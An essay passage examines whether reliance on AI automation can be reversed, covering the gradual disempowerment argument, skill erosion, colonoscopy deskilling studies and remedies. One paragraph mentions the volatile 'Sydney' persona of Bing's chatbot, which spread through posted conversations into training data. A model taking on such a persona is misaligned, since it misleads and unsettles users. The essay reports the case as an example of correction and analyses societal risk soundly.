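If AI solved many open problems in this way, it would show that AI can find things people had missed. It would be much weaker evidence that AI can come up with new kinds of question, because somebody has already decided that an open problem is worth solving. Hao and colleagues worry that AI directs scientists towards solving known problems and away from finding new ones. Fast proofs could give mathematicians more time to invent questions, but they could also attract students and funding to the subjects where AI makes the quickest progress, even if people working elsewhere had better ideas.

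## Whether reliance on efficient automation can be reversed

A mathematician who gets her proofs from an AI system can still write one herself, because she learned how before the system existed, but her students may never learn. If the system later became unreliable or too expensive, their department might have nobody who could write proofs without it. In a society that relied on AI for most of its work, ordinary people could also lose the power to insist on a change, if companies and governments no longer needed anything from them. This kind of lock-in could arise without anyone choosing it, unlike a permanent AI-run institution, which founders would have to build on purpose.

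### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or refusing to buy something, but perhaps more because none of these systems can run without people. Firms have to pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep people healthy and educated. In the United States, pay for labour amounts to about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending to about 70%.

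AI could end this dependence one job at a time. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the rest, but AI may eventually do the rest too. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical hammer manufacturer who doesn't want to sack workers he has known for years, but whose competitor buys robots. If wages account for £6 of the cost of a £10 hammer and robots do the same work for £2, the competitor can sell hammers for £6. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the first manufacturer has to buy robots or close.

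Kulveit and colleagues list other pressures to replace workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system in moments, while a person takes years to train. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that don't apply to software. Students and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the replacement happen sooner.

The early stages could look like success. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People might also stay rich through investments or state payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

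### From the economy to the state and culture

Suppose most employers have followed the hammer manufacturer, and the government meets voters' demands for a guaranteed income by taxing AI companies. This prevents poverty, but it also weakens workers' bargaining power with the government. If their share of tax revenue falls from £70 in every £100 to £5, the amount lost when a tenth of them strike falls from about £7 to 50p. The government can also threaten to stop the strikers' payments. People have protected themselves from the economy by relying more heavily on the state, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden.

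Governments have their own reasons to automate. Rival states are doing it, and software doesn't take bribes or refuse orders. Once AI systems draft laws, run offices and patrol the streets, officials need the consent of fewer people. Laws may also become so complicated that citizens need AI to understand them.

People who objected would then have to persuade one another, perhaps through news services and digital companions run by the same AI companies. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence laws and public opinion, and AI companies could do the same with better tools. The government could regulate what AI systems tell people, but that would give it more control over what citizens learn about the government.

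Culture could also lose what remains of the natural selection that Hanson described, because AI systems could keep spreading a belief even if it ruined everyone who held it. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example of culture carried by machines in "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was small, and developers now usually adjust their public models to prevent such behaviour, so the case is also an example of successful correction.

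Oil states offer a partial test of the political argument. Kulveit told CBS News that they tend to be authoritarian because their rulers don't rely on most citizens for taxes. Political scientists disagree about how much oil is to blame. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that, over the long run, oil did not make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that it had made them more authoritarian since the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a fall in the state's dependence on its citizens. But even an oil state needs human police and soldiers, so these cases can't show what would happen if a state didn't need them.

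Retired people don't fit the theory well. They pay less tax than workers and don't fight, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. This may last only because most voters have elderly parents or expect to retire themselves. Being needed doesn't guarantee influence either. Slave owners in the American South depended on enslaved people's labour but allowed them no political rights. Influence depends on being able to withhold something the powerful want, and voters can do that only while officials respect the result.

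### How skills fade

People who want to rely less on AI need to know how to do the work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation may leave them without that skill. Designers automate what they can and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, so the operator faces the hardest moments with the least practice. More reliable machines reduce that practice further. An operator whose machine needs help 200 times a year stays in practice, but one whose machine needs help every five years will take over only about eight times in a 40-year career.

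The loss of skill can stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge suggested that automated systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this passage to computer security. The review *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that passive supervisors lose track of what the system is doing, so they may not notice a fault.

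In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots kept the nose too high until the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators noted that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. But flying has become much safer since airlines automated it, so the loss of manual flying skill may have been worth accepting.

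Jaeho Kim, Seokhyun Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, define AI lock-in as a state in which excessive reliance on AI erodes people's skills, leaves them less able to function independently, and makes society vulnerable when AI systems fail or an enemy tampers with them. They argue that lock-in is already emerging among individuals, in society and at the national level, and that a war or a service failure could make it much worse. They draw on scenarios ranging from one person's fading skills to the failure of national infrastructure, which show how the harm could spread but not how likely it is. They offer guidance for each level and urge people to prepare before the dependence becomes irreversible.

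This definition covers both brittleness and lock-in. If the AI systems that run a power grid fail and nobody can operate it by hand, the grid is brittle. It is locked in only if people also can't train new operators or buy a different system.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) uses a mathematical model to connect the loss of skill with lock-in. In the model, people face a switching cost when they give up AI, whereas this cost usually comes with adopting something new. It arises because their own skill has declined, and it grows the longer they have used AI. A temporary advantage could therefore have lasting effects.

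Suppose a translator earns 100 a day unaided and 110 with AI, but each year of using AI cuts what she could earn unaided by 10%. The supplier then raises its price, so she earns only 85 a day with AI. If this happens after one year, she can earn 90 without AI, so she stops using it. If it happens after two years, she can earn only 81 without it, so she may keep paying. But if her skill would return as fast as it faded, quitting would earn her 81, 90 and then 100 a day over the next three years, which is more in total than earning 85 a day with AI. She is then locked in only if she can't afford to earn less in the first year or doesn't expect her skill to return.

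The model also includes an opposing pressure. As more people use AI, their work becomes less distinctive, so unaided work can become more valuable. Earlier research with these two forces found that a population could settle into a state of either little AI use and high skill or heavy use and low skill.

### Deskilling in colonoscopy

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use the procedure to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was then on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

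The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

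Other changes could explain some or all of this. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of these diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The biggest falls were at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which could partly reflect unusually high rates in the first period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

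The results with AI switched on are another reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference was not statistically significant. In randomised trials, AI has raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so either the doctors had become less attentive even with AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, but the study was too small to show much about them.

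Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, since doctors with decades of experience are more likely to lose a habit of attention in three months than to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They might also regain the habit quickly.

A Norwegian trial supports this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The outcome was the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

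| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI, and neither group performed significantly worse after AI than before it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once AI is withdrawn.

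The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were also learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors did not become worse at detecting adenomas without AI after they began using it, and those who already found the most improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a published response, calls this a reassuring signal, but three years of ordinary practice could also have improved the results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence about clinicians' skills after AI exposure only in the Polish study and treats that evidence as an early signal.

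Evidence from office work is weaker. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) cites a survey in which knowledge workers said they put less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. Those who trusted it more reported less critical thinking. Self-reported effort doesn't show whether workers could still do the tasks without AI, and putting in less effort may be sensible when AI does a task well.

None of these studies followed people who had stopped doing a job. The doctors still guided the instrument and looked at the screen themselves, so the results provide little evidence about a hospital where machines had done every colonoscopy for 20 years.

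### Who could reverse the dependence

Human ownership of AI is the first defence against human disempowerment. Some critics of the disempowerment argument expect governments to deny AI systems strong property rights until people trust the systems' values, so the profits from AI would still belong to people. Everyone might own part of the economy through a fund or receive a share of the taxes on AI. If the economy grew a thousandfold, people who owned 0.1% of it would together have as much as the whole world produces today.

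David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that legal ownership would give people control. He told Robert Wiblin that kings who once owned everything became figureheads with little freedom to act. He also thinks people who produced nothing and decided nothing might lose their property, though he doesn't think this is certain, since supporting them would cost very little. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions the English aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its great wealth. Many of these families stayed rich, so their history supports the prediction of relative disempowerment more than that of absolute disempowerment.

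*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, accepts that culture would no longer have to keep people productive, and therefore alive, once AI had made their labour obsolete. It also credits *Gradual Disempowerment* with showing how competition contributes to two more familiar dangers, misaligned AI and the concentration of power. A sceptic could infer that preventing those two dangers would be enough, but that depends on what "aligned" means. AI that does exactly what a hammer manufacturer wants will still replace his workers, because he wants to stay in business. AI that served everyone's considered interests might advise against replacing them, but no company would profit by building it.

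Voters and regulators could act directly if a large majority saw the danger, by taxing AI or reserving certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such measures but expect most of them to be stopgaps, because each gives up some of AI's benefits and so rewards anyone who evades it. If keeping people in charge cut a country's growth from 5% a year to 3%, a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 5% would be 47% larger after 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think success will depend on international coordination. Voters would also have to act while their votes still counted, when rising wages might make the danger easy to ignore.

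Using rival suppliers limits dependence on one company, but not on AI in general. If a hospital uses two AI services that are each down 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, it will be without both for about 53 minutes a year. If both run in the same company's data centres, which are down 0.2% of the time, it will be without both for at least 17 hours a year. Toyota discovered a hidden shared dependence of this sort after the 2011 earthquake in Japan.

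People can often relearn skills. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Restoring the training was fairly easy because merchant navy schools had never stopped teaching it, much as breeders had kept the normal maize that farmers needed after the blight. Doctors are already taking precautions. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy sets out how they should acquire and maintain competence with AI.

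### Costly and impossible reversals

Whether a lost skill can return depends partly on when people start to rebuild it. Suppose a profession has 100 experts, of whom 4 retire each year, and 4 trainees qualify each year after ten years' training. If employers stop taking trainees, nothing seems to change for ten years, because those already in training keep qualifying. Then the number of experts falls by 4 a year. If employers start taking trainees again after 15 years, 80 experts remain, but only 40 will be left when the first new trainee qualifies. The recovery will be slow and expensive. If employers wait 35 years, no experts will be left to teach new trainees.

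In the model presented in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a society that delegated a capability to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. The paper compares this to *Buchnera*, a bacterium that has lost about 87% of its ancestral genes over more than 200 million years of living inside insects. The estimate depends on the assumption that a lost capability returns only through very slow "re-seeding". But people, unlike bacteria, can learn from books, recordings and retired experts, and after ten years of delegation most professions would still have thousands of members who remembered the old methods.

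A dependence can also be impossible to end safely even if people still know how to do without it. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser fed nearly half the world's people. Farmers know how to grow crops without it, but giving it up quickly would cause famine. Few people regard this as a loss of freedom, since many companies make fertiliser and governments can regulate them. Dependence on AI would be more dangerous if the systems people couldn't do without also controlled the police, the courts and the information people needed to judge those systems.

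Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, and their argument depends on this combination. Retraining workers would not help people who lacked the power to get the jobs back. The measurements of deskilling are far from showing such a loss. They show at most a modest decline, which may be temporary, in a profession that can still turn the AI off. If a government or a large company seriously tried to restore human control and failed, despite having the money to retrain people, that would be evidence of a dependence that is very hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues propose earlier warning signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. They think intervention is still possible, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

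Organisations can preserve the ability to work without AI. *The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills" and estimates that, when AI performs at a certain high level, doing 20% of tasks without it would preserve 92% more capability than doing none. The estimate comes from a model, and 92% more may still be very little. For example, people who would otherwise keep a tenth of their original skill would keep about a fifth. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, recommends "strategic friction", requiring people to take part at set points in an otherwise automated process.

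Both proposals cost money in normal operation, like the spare parts that the jar factory's owners cut. If AI does a day's work for £100 and a person does it for £300, one unaided day in a five-day week raises the weekly cost from £500 to £700. A hospital might accept that for a few emergency skills, but a hammer manufacturer could not afford it for long unless the law required its rivals to do the same.
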